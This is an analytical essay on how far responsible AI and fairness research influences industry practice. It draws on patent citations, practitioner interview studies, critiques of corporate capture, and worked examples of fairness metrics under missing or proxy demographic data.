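Ahmed and colleagues conclude that companies' inventions seldom draw on responsible AI research. That is clearly true in absolute terms, but a small field will receive few citations even if inventors read it eagerly. Of the 15,632 university AI papers that US patents cited, 396 (2.5%) concerned responsible AI. The researchers also use 2.5% as a reference line for responsible AI's share of all AI papers. If its share of university AI papers is close to that, inventors cited responsible AI about as often, paper for paper, as other AI research.

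Responsible AI made up only about 1.2% of the company AI papers that US patents cited, and less than 1% of the AI papers from either source that AI patents cited. But companies publish proportionally less on responsible AI. The AI patent data also end in 2018, the year of the earliest responsible AI conference papers in the data, so inventors had little time to cite work from a field that was still forming.

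The companies whose patents most often cited responsible AI papers were again IBM, Microsoft and Google. Ahmed and colleagues explain this through "absorptive capacity", the idea that a company needs to do its own research to recognise and apply other people's. That is plausible, but these companies also file many patents, and the ranking does not adjust for that.

Some of the most important uses of ethics research don't show up in patents. If a company abandons a product, rewrites a consent form or tests a model on more groups of people because of a study, it has no invention to patent. Auditing a model with IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit doesn't produce a patent either. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that much responsible AI research cannot lead to a patent and that research takes years to reach products. Companies may also apply research that they never publish.

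A citation can also exaggerate influence. *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles* (Li and Bu, 2026) studied the reverse link, scientific papers that cite patents. Three language models classified 1,544 of these citations by purpose and position in the article. Citations that gave background were mostly neutral in tone and appeared in introductions, while citations of technology the researchers had adopted were more likely to appear in the methods. Li and Bu therefore warn against treating a citation as direct evidence that knowledge has passed from one field to the other. The warning seems to apply equally to patents that cite papers, since an inventor may cite a fairness paper only to describe the problem.

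Company publications may also be symbolic. Ahmed and colleagues mention later work by Ahmed, Polidoro and Das, in which patent citations suggest that companies' responsible AI papers may serve regulatory or reputational purposes more than product development. A company can gain credit with regulators for a good paper on explainability even if its engineers don't read it.

### Six years of studies in industry

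The broadest review, published by Deng and colleagues in August 2026, covers 161 studies involving industry practitioners that appeared between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 participants. There were also 28 surveys and 26 workshop studies, but only two controlled experiments. The literature therefore contains plenty of evidence about what practitioners say, but little that could show whether research causes their decisions. The review excluded work on general software engineering, so McNamara and colleagues' experiment would not have qualified.

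Deng and colleagues count 130 of the 161 studies as having participants from the US, though they later give the US share as 38% without explaining the difference. Only nine studies included participants from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, whose Fairlearn toolkit they discuss, and all nine had previously published studies that met the criteria for the review. They began the search with 45 papers they already knew. Their familiarity with the field probably helped them find relevant work, and they report many negative findings, but outsiders might have judged the same studies differently.

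Studies have found that practitioners' awareness of AI ethics has grown. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work until a researcher asked about it, and some believed their work raised no ethical issues. Participants in more recent studies usually recognise these concerns even when ethics is not part of their job. Some of the better evidence comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They described a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. A change in participants cannot explain this result, but three years of public debate about AI might explain it as well as any research does.

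Practitioners also use more of the tools. Before 2022, researchers often had to introduce fairness toolkits to their participants, many of whom had never heard of them. In studies since 2023, many participants already used such tools, and some had adapted them. For example, data scientists and product managers have rewritten fairness checklist items to suit their projects, and engineers have changed standard methods for explaining a model's output to show the features their clients care about. This is the clearest sign in the literature of instrumental use, but it may overstate the trend. Companies have created more specialist jobs in responsible AI, so recent studies may include more of the people most likely to use the tools.

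Using a tool does not guarantee a better decision. In a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists trusted charts from interpretability tools that they did not fully understand, and as a result explained away suspicious behaviour in their models. Studies from 2023 to 2025 report similar mistakes. More than 120 of the 161 papers describe practitioners who lacked the necessary expertise, including some responsible for this work. Counting a toolkit's users will therefore overestimate its usefulness.

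The fit between research and particular products has improved much less. In more than 100 of the papers, researchers reported that tools, guidelines and policies were too abstract to apply to real development work. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the US and Europe, Bughin found that organisations still struggled to apply large technology companies' responsible AI guidelines because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development.

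The tools still focus mainly on testing, as they did in Morley and colleagues' table, and offer little help with earlier choices, such as how to define the problem or label the data. Hospital teams also want tools that account for clinical guidelines, while lenders must work with legal definitions of discrimination and limits on the personal data they may collect. Only 19 of the 161 papers proposed something designed for a particular application, industry or stage of development.

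Generative AI has made the mismatch worse. Standard fairness toolkits were designed for older systems that make predictions or sort cases into categories. They offer almost no help to a team that needs to know whether its customer service chatbot invents facts or manipulates people over a long conversation. Most of the studies also examined these older systems, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how far the findings apply to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

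## The argument that researchers are isolated from engineering

Ethics tools may fit products badly for several reasons. According to the ivory tower critique, the cause is distance: the people who write the papers know too little about engineering to produce anything that engineers could use. Critics usually put this forward as a complaint, but it contains an argument:

1. AI ethics researchers do not know the constraints that product teams work under.
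2. Their methods therefore assume data, time or control that those teams lack.
3. The results therefore reach teams in a form they cannot use, or too late.
4. So the research does not help them.

Ethics research could fail to meet practitioners' needs even if researchers' distance from engineering is not the cause. A researcher might know exactly what a product team needs and still write something else, perhaps because journals are more likely to publish a new method than a manual for an old one. Practitioners' complaints about a method are evidence against the method, but they don't establish that its inventor is isolated from engineering.

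### What researchers know about product work

In 2019, AI developers in Finland seem to have had little to do with the academic discussion of AI ethics. For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI there, ranging from two firms with fewer than 25 employees to a consultancy with more than 100,000. All six said that taking ethics into account was useful for their organisation, but all six also said that their development practices did not take it into account. One of them, a chief technology officer, tried to avoid the word "ethics" because everyone understands it differently and people may decide that it has nothing to do with their work. Another, who led development at a healthcare software company, thought that most companies, except perhaps Google and a few others, were hardly affected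 by the discussion because their AI was not advanced enough to need much ethical thought.

Vakkuri and colleagues avoided the word "ethics" in most of their interview questions. They asked, for example, whether anyone could trace a decision made during development back to the person behind it. The developers had a good deal to say about such matters. Four of the five companies had taken steps to record who decided what and why, and the healthcare company had removed features to make its system more predictable. They were working on what ethicists call transparency and accountability, but none of them used a tool or method designed for AI ethics.

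Vakkuri and colleagues conclude that the developers were not aware of the academic discussion. That may well be right, but the evidence is indirect, since it rests largely on the absence of ethics tools. The developer who mentioned Google evidently knew that some discussion was going on. The finding also concerns the wrong group, because the ivory tower critique is about what researchers know of engineering, while these interviews show what six practitioners knew of research. People who have not read the research can't say whether it would have been relevant.

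Ethics professionals are better placed to judge because they deal with both research and engineering. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the US who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, or had done so in the previous three years. Half were at social media companies and half at companies that sell to businesses. Several said that putting research into a product takes skills that researchers may not have, such as coordinating teams, planning a product and experimenting quickly on a real system.

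Outsiders may find it hard to learn about engineering practice even if they try. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) sent unsolicited emails to 73 practitioners and got one interview. People often declined because of non-disclosure agreements or other worries about confidentiality. Companies' own rules therefore helped to keep these researchers out, whereas the term "ivory tower" suggests that researchers choose to keep their distance.

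The best objection to the premise is that many of the researchers already work in industry. Microsoft (2022) listed 17 accepted papers among its contributions to that year's Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), one of the field's main meetings. Many of Harvey's co-authors had measured the same harms in their jobs at companies. Deng and colleagues found that about 20% of the studies they reviewed had authors from industry. So researchers as a group know a great deal about the constraints on product teams. It is less clear that this knowledge reaches the people who invent new metrics, who may work in another department and read other journals.

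### What the methods take for granted

Ahlawat and colleagues report that seven of their 26 interviewees found much of the academic literature on fairness, toxicity and explainability inapplicable to their work. The recurring example was fairness methods that require demographic data, which teams often do not have.

Ethics teams may also lack access to the system itself. One interviewee's product colleagues gave the ethics team no way to test the version customers would use, so the team had to write programs to scrape data from it in order to audit it properly. Another interviewee said product teams nearly always think about responsible AI at the very end of development. This interviewee therefore focused on fixes that would still work at that point and spent less time on recommendations such as collecting new data. Even a sound paper on building a more representative dataset may be no use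 to a team at that stage.

Seven out of 26 can't be treated as a rate of 27%, because the interviewer chose questions to suit each person and some of the other 19 may never have discussed the literature. The seven are still worth listening to. Ethics professionals tend to know the research, so the objection that practitioners dismiss what they have not read applies much less to them than to the Finnish developers.

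Interviewees also said they had exhausted the existing research on problems from fairness to misinformation. This suggests that they had used the available research and needed more, which is a somewhat different complaint from saying that researchers are out of touch. One said that many of the problems they were solving were new, which is plausible for 2023, when companies were racing to put generative AI into their products. Eleven described their team's work as applied research and development, and one said that "the real responsible AI innovation is happening in products". When products change faster than scholars can study them, even researchers who understand engineering will fall behind. The complaint about demographic data supports the critique better, because the problem there is the methods' assumptions.

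### The form and timing of results

Harvey and colleagues studied whether practitioners can use what researchers publish by interviewing 12 people whose work included testing language-model systems for representational harms. A system causes such a harm when it demeans a social group, shows it in a worse light than others or fails to recognise that the group exists. The interviewees knew a range of the many datasets, benchmarks and other tools that researchers have published for measuring these harms. But at most two of the 12 used any given tool, and all 12 had rejected some tools because they were not specific enough.

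One interviewee was testing a system for the workplace, and tests written for ordinary chat did not cover what might happen there. Another said that after running a test "you end up with a number" and must then decide when that number becomes a problem. A third worked for a company that wanted a small set of cases, perhaps 30, that a system must pass before release, and it was unclear how to draw them from a large benchmark.

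No published test could fit all of these products, however well its designer understood engineering. Harvey and colleagues point out that a test may be harder to adapt to other systems the more closely it fits one. They hold practitioners responsible for some of the adapting, but think designers could make it much easier. They also found that practitioners sometimes don't use tools that would help them, for example because they have no time to look for a suitable test or have promised customers not to send their data to third-party software. The researchers suspect that people who had run into trouble were more likely to take part, so the interviews are good evidence of what the obstacles are but not of how common they are.

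Timing causes difficulty even inside a company. According to Ahlawat and colleagues, product teams typically work towards goals two weeks to three months away, while ethics teams want to plan much further ahead. A university researcher who has to design a study, run it and get it through peer review will rarely finish within three months.

Earlier results would not always have helped, though. Interviewees who worked on generative AI said that companies had known before release about some of the faults that later dominated the news, but had not prioritized fixing them.

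### How research gets into a product

Some research does reach products after ethics professionals have reworked it. Ahlawat and colleagues describe the usual steps. An ethics team builds a metric or tool for one product and tests it there. If it proves useful, the team packages it for others to run and eventually builds it into software that the whole company shares. Some companies add fairness metrics to their A/B testing platform, which compares two versions of a product by showing them to different users. Engineers can then see how a change affects fairness alongside how it affects the business.

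The ethics team also simplifies research and measurements for engineers. A global company may be able to measure how well a model works for hundreds of groups of users, which is more results than an engineer can take in at a glance. One team therefore summarised the results by how much performance varied between groups and which groups were outliers. Other interviewees turned research on how people interact with AI into concrete guidelines for products. Roles overlapped in this work, since engineers ran research projects and researchers wrote software.

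These examples count against the claim that the research does not help, even if an engineer reading a fairness score on an internal dashboard does not know that the score is based on an academic paper.

Nevertheless, only a narrow range of ethics work reaches the product. Ahlawat and colleagues call this a "minimum viable ethics", after the "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company will release. Interviewees could usually get a product changed if they presented an ethical problem as a legal risk or a flaw in the product's quality, or presented the change as a response to a public crisis. Other concerns seldom led to changes. An engineer who wanted to promote local content about civic life met resistance because such a "little sliver of content" would not affect the product team's main targets. Another interviewee had worked on transparency and explainability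 until the team moved to legal compliance, and felt that the team was now doing the right thing for the company but not for its users.

Oldfield describes a similar mismatch of aims after repeating a 2019 survey of practitioners. Research and regulation focus on removing bias from models, while practitioners focus on avoiding bad publicity. Some practitioners thought it acceptable to save money on proper checks and pay for public relations if something went wrong. Oldfield doesn't say how many held this view, and she promotes her own software and professional accreditation as a remedy. Deng and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Oldfield and others, which found that a larger share of practitioners saw fairness as an important concern than in 2019. The two findings are compatible, since a developer can care about fairness while working for a company that is mainly concerned with publicity.

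If Ahlawat and colleagues are right, a very practical paper about harm to a small group of users would meet the same resistance as an abstract one. They trace the narrowness to commercial goals and to ethics teams' lack of authority over products, not to academics' isolation. But they ask researchers for more applied work, such as methods for partial or approximate data and ways to improve a model after its release. They also want papers to state clearly how to reproduce a method and where it applies. These modest requests imply that academic research could help more than it does, even if it could not change what companies reward.

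### Whether ethics research should be practical

The argument so far assumes that AI ethics research should help product teams, but some of that research has another purpose. Research arguing that employers should not use software to read job applicants' emotions will not help a team building such software, and that is not a flaw in the research. The public's priorities may also differ from those of practitioners. In a 2022 study by Jakesch and colleagues, which Deng and colleagues describe, a representative sample of Americans gave transparency, accountability and privacy a higher priority than AI practitioners did. Researchers who let practitioners decide what is relevant might neglect what matters to the public.

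Some distance from engineering can also help researchers notice problems that a developer with a deadline could easily miss. The Finnish developers thought that the people who used their systems, such as workers at a paper mill, did not need to know how the systems worked. They also thought that users were responsible for judging whether to follow a system's suggestions. Vakkuri and colleagues observed that these two opinions are hard to reconcile, because people who do not understand a system will struggle to judge its advice.

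Abstraction is harder to defend in research that claims to guide practice. Estrada (2020) argues in *Ideal theory in AI ethics* that the field relies too much on "ideal theory". Estrada uses the term in the philosopher Charles Mills's sense, to mean moral theory that focuses on idealised people and institutions and marginalises actual ones. Estrada builds on a 2020 paper by Fazelpour and Lipton, who argued that the formal models in fairness research overlook injustices, distort harms and give little guidance in real cases.

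The equal opportunity metric shows how this can happen. In the earlier hiring example, 50 people in group A and 20 in group B were qualified, and the tool picked 80% of the qualified people in each group. Now suppose that 50 people in group B could in fact do the job. The company learned what "qualified" looks like from the ratings of past managers, who had underrated people from group B, so its data mark only 20 of them as qualified. The tool still satisfies the formula:

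40/50 = 16/20 = 80%

Among the people who could actually do the job, however, the tool selects 40 of 50 in group A (80%) and 16 of 50 in group B (32%). The arithmetic is correct, but the metric measures equal opportunity only if the data are fair, and they may be unfair, for example because of past discrimination.

Philosophers often distinguish abstraction, which leaves details out, from idealisation, which assumes something false. The principle that employers should not reject people because of their race leaves out almost everything about any particular employer, and this does not weaken it. The hiring tool goes wrong because its makers assume their data is fair when it is not. So the fact that moral inquiry is abstract is a good defence of a principle, but a poor defence of a method that somebody will run on real data.

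Estrada suggests that ideal theory appeals to the field partly because its members come from so many disciplines. Two scholars with different training can easily agree that fairness is a virtue and start to build on that, but they would need much longer to agree on what fairness requires in various real cases. Estrada also thinks that abstract work suits the technology companies that fund the field, because it draws attention away from how they make their money.

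Estrada bases this criticism on experience and does not count how many papers it fits. The habit is evidently not universal, since Estrada also names three books, by Ruha Benjamin, Virginia Eubanks and Safiya Noble, as foundational for the field and praises all three for concentrating on what technology does to actual people.

Estrada and the practitioners who complain about the ivory tower both want research that deals with the real world, but they mean different parts of it. Ahlawat's interviewees wanted methods that work with incomplete data. Estrada wants research on workers and marginalised communities, and regrets that researchers so rarely argue for prohibiting a technology. A product team could have little interest in such work even if it were realistic.

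### The charge that researchers are too close to industry

Estrada's suspicion about funding points to a charge that seems to contradict the ivory tower critique. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) argues that companies have too much influence over the people who ought to scrutinise them. The conference's 2021 sponsors included DeepMind, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Twitter and several charitable foundations. At least nine members of its steering committee gave a technology company as their affiliation, and Microsoft alone listed nine. The paper also cites research finding that a large majority of AI ethics faculty at leading US computer science departments had received money from large technology companies.

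Their main example is a paper the conference published in 2021. Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University had audited a product from Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job applicants. They checked the product's selection rates against the 0.8 rule of thumb in US employment law, and it passed. Pymetrics paid for the audit and set its scope. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive.

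The paper disclosed all this and stated that Pymetrics had not altered the audit's methods or results. Young and colleagues reply that disclosure does not make research independent. They doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the product had failed, and they object that the researchers accepted the company's narrow definition of fairness. Pymetrics advertised its product as independently audited. Young and colleagues attribute this to the paper's publication, but the company article they cite is dated May 2020, before the conference.

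Evidence from medicine gives some reason to take the worry seriously. Young and colleagues cite reviews of clinical trials which found that company-funded trials more often reached results that favored the company, even when their methods were rigorous. Without anyone falsifying anything, companies can influence the overall picture through which results appear and how authors interpret them. For AI ethics, Young and colleagues rely mainly on the Pymetrics case and the conference's own arrangements, which are enough to establish a conflict of interest but not to measure its effect on findings.

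They also think that closeness to industry affects which questions researchers ask. Papers at the conference often cover only data and models, and leave out the politics of how people use them. A researcher who wants to be useful to a hiring company will probably ask how to make its screening tool fairer, rather than whether it should use software to screen people at all. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to end researchers' isolation through more applied research, because a product team is likely to welcome the first question and ignore the second.

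The two charges can both be true because there are several ways of being close to industry. A university laboratory may take a company's money without seeing any of its products, so it could be both dependent on industry and ignorant of engineering. The field is also closer to some companies than to others. IBM, Google and Microsoft employ researchers who publish at its conferences, while the small Finnish firms had no ethics tools. Concern about capture applies most directly to research that large companies fund or write, and the ivory tower critique applies most directly to methods that academics design without seeing how a product team would use them. Neither charge may apply to a philosopher who argues against emotion-reading software, has no company funding and does not wish to advise the software's makers.

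Reducing researchers' isolation from engineering can also reduce their independence. Young and colleagues report that the Pymetrics auditors saw source code and details of the model's design that the company normally keeps secret. Isolated researchers lack this kind of access, which the auditors got by agreeing to let the company decide what they would examine.

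## Fairness methods and missing demographic data

Missing demographic data is probably the best example critics of AI ethics research have. Many fairness methods work only if a company knows the race or sex of each person its system judges, and companies often don't know. Some of the ethics professionals whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed raised this problem. This complaint is easier to check than most complaints about academic work, because readers can see from a method's formula whether it needs demographic data.

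### What the metric needs

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed the equal opportunity metric used in the earlier hiring examples. The metric compares groups' true positive rates, the share of qualified people in each group whom a system accepts. In lending, qualified people are those who would repay the loan.

To calculate these rates, a lender needs to know three things about each applicant: whether it approved them, whether they were qualified, and which group they belong to. The second is already hard to know, since a rejected applicant never gets the chance to repay. Hardt and colleagues say at the start of their paper that they assume all three are available.

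A lending model that isn't given applicants' race can still treat racial groups differently, because an address can reveal much of the same information. The lender therefore still needs data on race to test the model for these differences.

Hardt and colleagues also proposed a fix, in which the lender keeps its existing credit score but sets a separate cut-off for each group so that the true positive rates match. This requires more data than the test alone, because the lender must also know the group of every new applicant.

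### How wrong labels distort the gap

Suppose a lender has 100 qualified applicants in each of two groups and approves 80 from group A and 60 from group B, a true gap of 20 percentage points. The lender doesn't know which group each applicant belongs to, so it guesses from a proxy, meaning information correlated with group membership, such as surname or address. The guess is wrong for 20% of each group, and the errors are unrelated to who was approved.

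The 100 people labelled A then include 80 real members of A, of whom the lender approved 64, and 20 members of B, of whom it approved 12, so the measured approval rate is 76%. The people labelled B include 80 real members of B, of whom the lender approved 48, and 20 members of A, of whom it approved 16, so the measured rate is 64%. The lender therefore sees a gap of 12 percentage points.

The same reasoning works for any rates. If the true rates are a and b, and the proxy mislabels a share e of each group:

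measured rate for A = (1 − e)a + eb

measured rate for B = (1 − e)b + ea

measured gap = (1 − 2e)(a − b)

With an error rate of e = 0.2, the measured gap is 0.6 times the true gap. With e = 0.5, the proxy is no better than a coin toss and the measured gap is zero. So a lender that measures a small gap with a poor proxy may have a much larger true gap.

This rule holds only if the two groups have equal numbers of qualified people and the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to approval. The table shows what can happen otherwise, with true rates of 80% and 60% in every row.

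| The proxy's mistakes | Measured rate, A | Measured rate, B | Measured gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 20% of each group, unrelated to approval | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| The same, but with 900 qualified people in A and 100 in B | 79.5% | 73.8% | 5.6 points |
| 20 of the 100 people in B labelled A, all of them approved | 83.3% | 50% | 33.3 points |
| 20 of the 100 people in B labelled A, all of them rejected | 66.7% | 75% | 8.3 points in B's favour |

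If group A has 900 people and group B has 100, mislabelling 20% of each group leaves 180 members of A and only 80 members of B labelled as B. The measured gap between the groups then shrinks by nearly three quarters. This is a realistic worry because the groups that fairness tests are meant to protect are often minorities.

Errors in guessing race can also be related to approval. If a lender guesses race from addresses, it may label a Black applicant in a mostly White suburb as White. If residents of that suburb tend to have higher incomes, the applicant is also more likely to get the loan, and the lender will overestimate the racial gap in approvals. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fairness methods for incomplete demographic data, likewise warns that a weak proxy can make bias look smaller or larger than it is.

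### Why companies lack the labels

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners on 25 product teams at ten companies, then surveyed 267 others, for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018). Of the survey respondents who answered the question, 70% said that tools for testing fairness without individual demographic data would be very or extremely useful. The researchers recruited through their contacts and sought out teams whose products had been in the news for bias, so their interviewees were probably more motivated than most practitioners.

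A few teams had tried to manage without the data. One data scientist in automated hiring described a tool that guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses. The team decided not to use it because it was unreliable. Other teams had only coarse information, such as the demographics of a whole school, and soon gave up on it for lack of time. An interviewee said such figures can mislead because a school might use the product only with its gifted or remedial students.

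In *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations to find out why the data was missing. Most of them worked at technology companies, and about 80% were in the US. Almost all described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Companies that collected their own data nearly always had gender and age, but few practitioners could get data on race unless they worked in employment, healthcare or, occasionally, finance. Most therefore didn't test for racial bias.

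Privacy law was one reason. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to certain kinds of data, including race but not gender or age. Few interviewees thought it banned collecting such data outright, and guidance from the UK's privacy regulator suggested companies could collect it to detect bias. But legal and privacy teams, even in American companies, often found it safer to refuse.

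When one social media team asked users whether they would share more about themselves to help make search results more diverse, most said no and wondered what the company would then stop showing them. Other practitioners feared bad publicity if a company already in trouble over its use of data began asking people for their race.

Lawyers also worried that if a company measured discrimination and then failed to fix it, the measurement could be used against it in court. Without clear rules on testing, not collecting demographic data can look safer.

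Practitioners also had to justify requests for data by showing that it would help meet the company's performance targets, which fairness work often didn't affect. Outside consultants and companies that sell software to other businesses often never saw their clients' data.

### What lenders do now

US lenders have worked around missing demographic data for years. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how financial institutions test for discrimination. Every interviewee at an institution covered by the lending laws described a team responsible for this testing. Mortgage lenders can use the race that applicants report, but for other loans many institutions estimate it from applicants' surnames and where they live, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). A federal regulator had indicated that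 this method was acceptable.

Black and colleagues say that lenders could ask borrowers for their race, but that acceptance of BISG has given them less reason to, particularly as the law requires lenders who ask to test for discrimination. BISG also covers only race, and information on disability, for example, is much harder to get.

Even when a lender has inferred race, the people who build its models usually can't see it. US law forbids lenders from basing decisions on race, so many institutions give demographic data only to a separate testing team. Some don't let the model's developers see the test results either. One engineer said that developers would be told to change a model without knowing what was wrong with it. Another institution gave developers a tool that estimated bias but limited how often they could run it, because repeated results might reveal applicants' race.

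Many lenders take the law to mean that they should not use demographic data at all when building a model. This reading rules out most of the methods researchers have proposed for reducing bias, including separate cut-offs for each group. Black and colleagues think a thorough legal review would clear many of the methods lenders avoid. Most interviewees relied mainly on removing one input at a time, retraining the model and checking whether the gap between groups had narrowed. Several said this no longer works for complex models.

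A few institutions had found a more ambitious approach that their lawyers accepted. They trained thousands of versions of a model and picked the fairest one whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the original. They were less worried about breaking the law because they used demographic data only to compare finished models.

Black and colleagues interviewed nobody from smaller institutions. After they collected their data, the regulator removed liability for unintentional disparities from its main lending regulation, which may give lenders less reason to run the tests. However, courts have consistently found that the underlying law still prohibits these disparities.

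### Other industries and general-purpose models

Outside lending, incomplete demographic data is still normal. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) notes that most institutions that audit their systems lack complete data, and that in some settings one group's labels are missing more often than another's. Even when every label is present, an audit's results can change between two runs because the computer started from different random numbers. An auditor must measure this variation before working out how much harm the missing labels do.

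For *Pragmatic Fairness* (2025), Smith, Burke and Fiesler interviewed 21 fairness experts from universities and industry about testing under business constraints. They argue that earlier research often concentrated on idealised conditions. Even with complete data, practitioners could still struggle to define fairness. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on 26 interviews in several countries, found that even people with expertise in AI had trouble defining what fairness required of their systems.

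That difficulty is greatest with general-purpose models. A loan model makes one kind of decision, and a lender can at least say what counts as qualified. A single language model might draft a cover letter, explain a diagnosis and write computer code, so there is no single approval rate to equalise. It can also be unclear whose group matters. If a manager asks a chatbot to write a reference for an employee, unfairness could affect the employee, who never used the chatbot and whose race the company running it cannot know.

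Deng and colleagues found that practitioners struggle to define "fair output" for such systems because the possible answers vary so much and the affected groups are so hard to identify. This is partly an old problem. In Holstein and colleagues' interviews, several teams had looked for suitable metrics in the research literature and often found none, especially in areas such as chatbots and web search, where the harm might be a demeaning stereotype rather than a lost job or loan.

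A company can make the problem manageable by testing one use at a time. If it uses a language model to screen job applicants, it again has decisions to count and applicants who are or aren't qualified. It can also run the kind of test described earlier, in which Gao, Jiang and Yan gave models pairs of applications that differed only in the name. The tester chooses the names, so no real applicant has to reveal their demographic group. But this test shows only how a model responds to a name. A model that ignored names could still reject qualified people from one group more often because they had attended less famous universities, and the company would need to know real applicants' groups to find out.

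### Methods for missing or unreliable labels

Researchers have a reply to the complaint, since they have spent years developing methods for this situation. One of the simplest reverses the arithmetic of the loan example. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, proved that a lender can train a fair model on unreliable group labels if it aims for a smaller measured gap:

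target for the measured gap = (1 − α − β) × largest acceptable true gap

Here α is the share of people labelled A who really belong to B, and β is the share of people labelled B who really belong to A. For equal opportunity, the lender calculates both shares among qualified people only. If the groups are equal in size and 20% of each is mislabelled, α and β are both 0.2. A lender willing to accept a true gap of 5 percentage points must therefore reduce the measured gap to 3 points.

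The lender first estimates the two error rates. Lamy and colleagues point to existing techniques that do this using only the unreliable labels. The lender then calculates the stricter target and trains the model with any standard fairness method that accepts such a target. The finished model can make decisions without data on an applicant's group. Lamy and colleagues added this condition because the law often requires it, so they considered at least one practical constraint.

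The correction handles groups of unequal size, but it still assumes that the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to who is approved. If they are related, as in the last two rows of the table, aiming for a smaller measured gap could make the model less fair. Lenders could check this assumption by comparing BISG's estimates with the race that mortgage applicants report, though credit card applicants might differ.

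More errors also mean the lender needs more data. In the example with 900 and 100 qualified people, α is about 0.03 and β about 0.69, so an acceptable true gap of 5 points becomes a target of 1.4 points for the measured gap. With 1,000 people, chance could move the measured gap by about six points in either direction, so the lender could not tell whether it had met the target.

The original method also deals with only two groups. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) presents a method that can handle several characteristics at once, each with more than two categories. Lenders need a method like this. One engineer told Black and colleagues that lenders must consider a two-by-seven grid of demographic groups, and reducing one gap between groups can widen another.

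Other methods use no group labels. Wang and colleagues describe a family of methods based on the philosopher John Rawls's principle of improving the position of the worst off. The developer trains the model to do better for whoever it currently serves worst. Those people may be scattered, unusual cases, however, and helping them might do nothing for a disadvantaged community. An ethics team at a social media company, interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues, came up with a related approach. The team wrote a simple metric for reducing differences between individual users' experiences, hoping that differences between groups would shrink as well.

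There is little sign that practitioners use the correction for unreliable labels, perhaps because it requires a company to guess people's groups and train a model on the guesses. Andrus and colleagues found that companies outside finance rarely used such guesses. Lenders make them routinely, but many refuse to train on them for legal reasons. A lender's testing team could still divide a measured gap by the same factor to estimate the true gap, without giving the developers any demographic data.

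### How much isolation explains

Influential fairness methods assumed demographic data that many teams lacked, and practitioners were right to complain. The example clearly supports that part of the ivory tower critique, but it is much weaker evidence that researchers work in isolation.

The metric needs group labels mainly because it compares groups. Nobody can find out whether a lender approves qualified Black and White applicants equally often without some information about who is Black and who is White. Years of engineering experience would not have helped Hardt and colleagues avoid this requirement. Better papers could not supply the data either, because the obstacles are privacy law, fear of lawsuits and users' distrust. Some of that distrust is reasonable, and Andrus and colleagues explicitly reject the idea that the overall goal should simply be to make such data easier to collect.

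Researchers with ties to industry also noticed the problem quickly. Holstein and colleagues, four of the five at Microsoft, reported it two years after the metric appeared. Lamy and colleagues, one of whom worked at Google, published their correction the following year.

A narrower and more convincing criticism is that researchers developed the mathematics faster than they learned how companies would be allowed to use it. Black and colleagues say that the developers of bias-reduction methods have paid too little attention to the tension between avoiding racial disparities and avoiding the use of race. They also say that measurement with inferred race has been studied less than other topics, and that theoretical work on many overlapping groups has not yet led to tools practitioners can use. To design a method that a bank would adopt, a researcher would need to talk to its lawyers and testing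 team. Bank engineers could be of limited help, since many were not allowed to see the demographic data.

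## The rival explanation that practitioners lack authority

According to the main rival to the ivory tower critique, practitioners often know what should be done but lack the authority to do it, so better research would change little. Some bank engineers, for example, may not see the results of fairness tests on their own models, and a better test would not give them access.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), an argument about military and abusive uses of AI, puts an extreme version of this view in symbols:

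(K ∧ ¬A) ⇒ M

(K ∧ V ∧ R) ⇒ ¬M

K is ethical knowledge, A is an institution's authority to block a use, M is military or abusive use, V is a legally protected veto, and R means that someone has identified a credible risk. The first line means that knowledge without authority leads to abuse. That is too strong, since plenty of systems never attract an abusive user. The paper's conclusion, that abuse is much less likely where someone holds a veto, is more plausible. But even this version requires some research, because the second line includes K and R as well as V, and a veto is no use to people who can't tell what to block.

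### From a principle to a launch date

Sociologists call it "decoupling" when an organisation adopts a policy or sets up a team but its products and decisions stay the same. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, give the example of a school principal who announces a programme to improve teaching but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. The teachers may ignore the programme, or they may follow it without their pupils learning any more. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to the second failure, because it is hard to measure whether an ethics intervention has worked.

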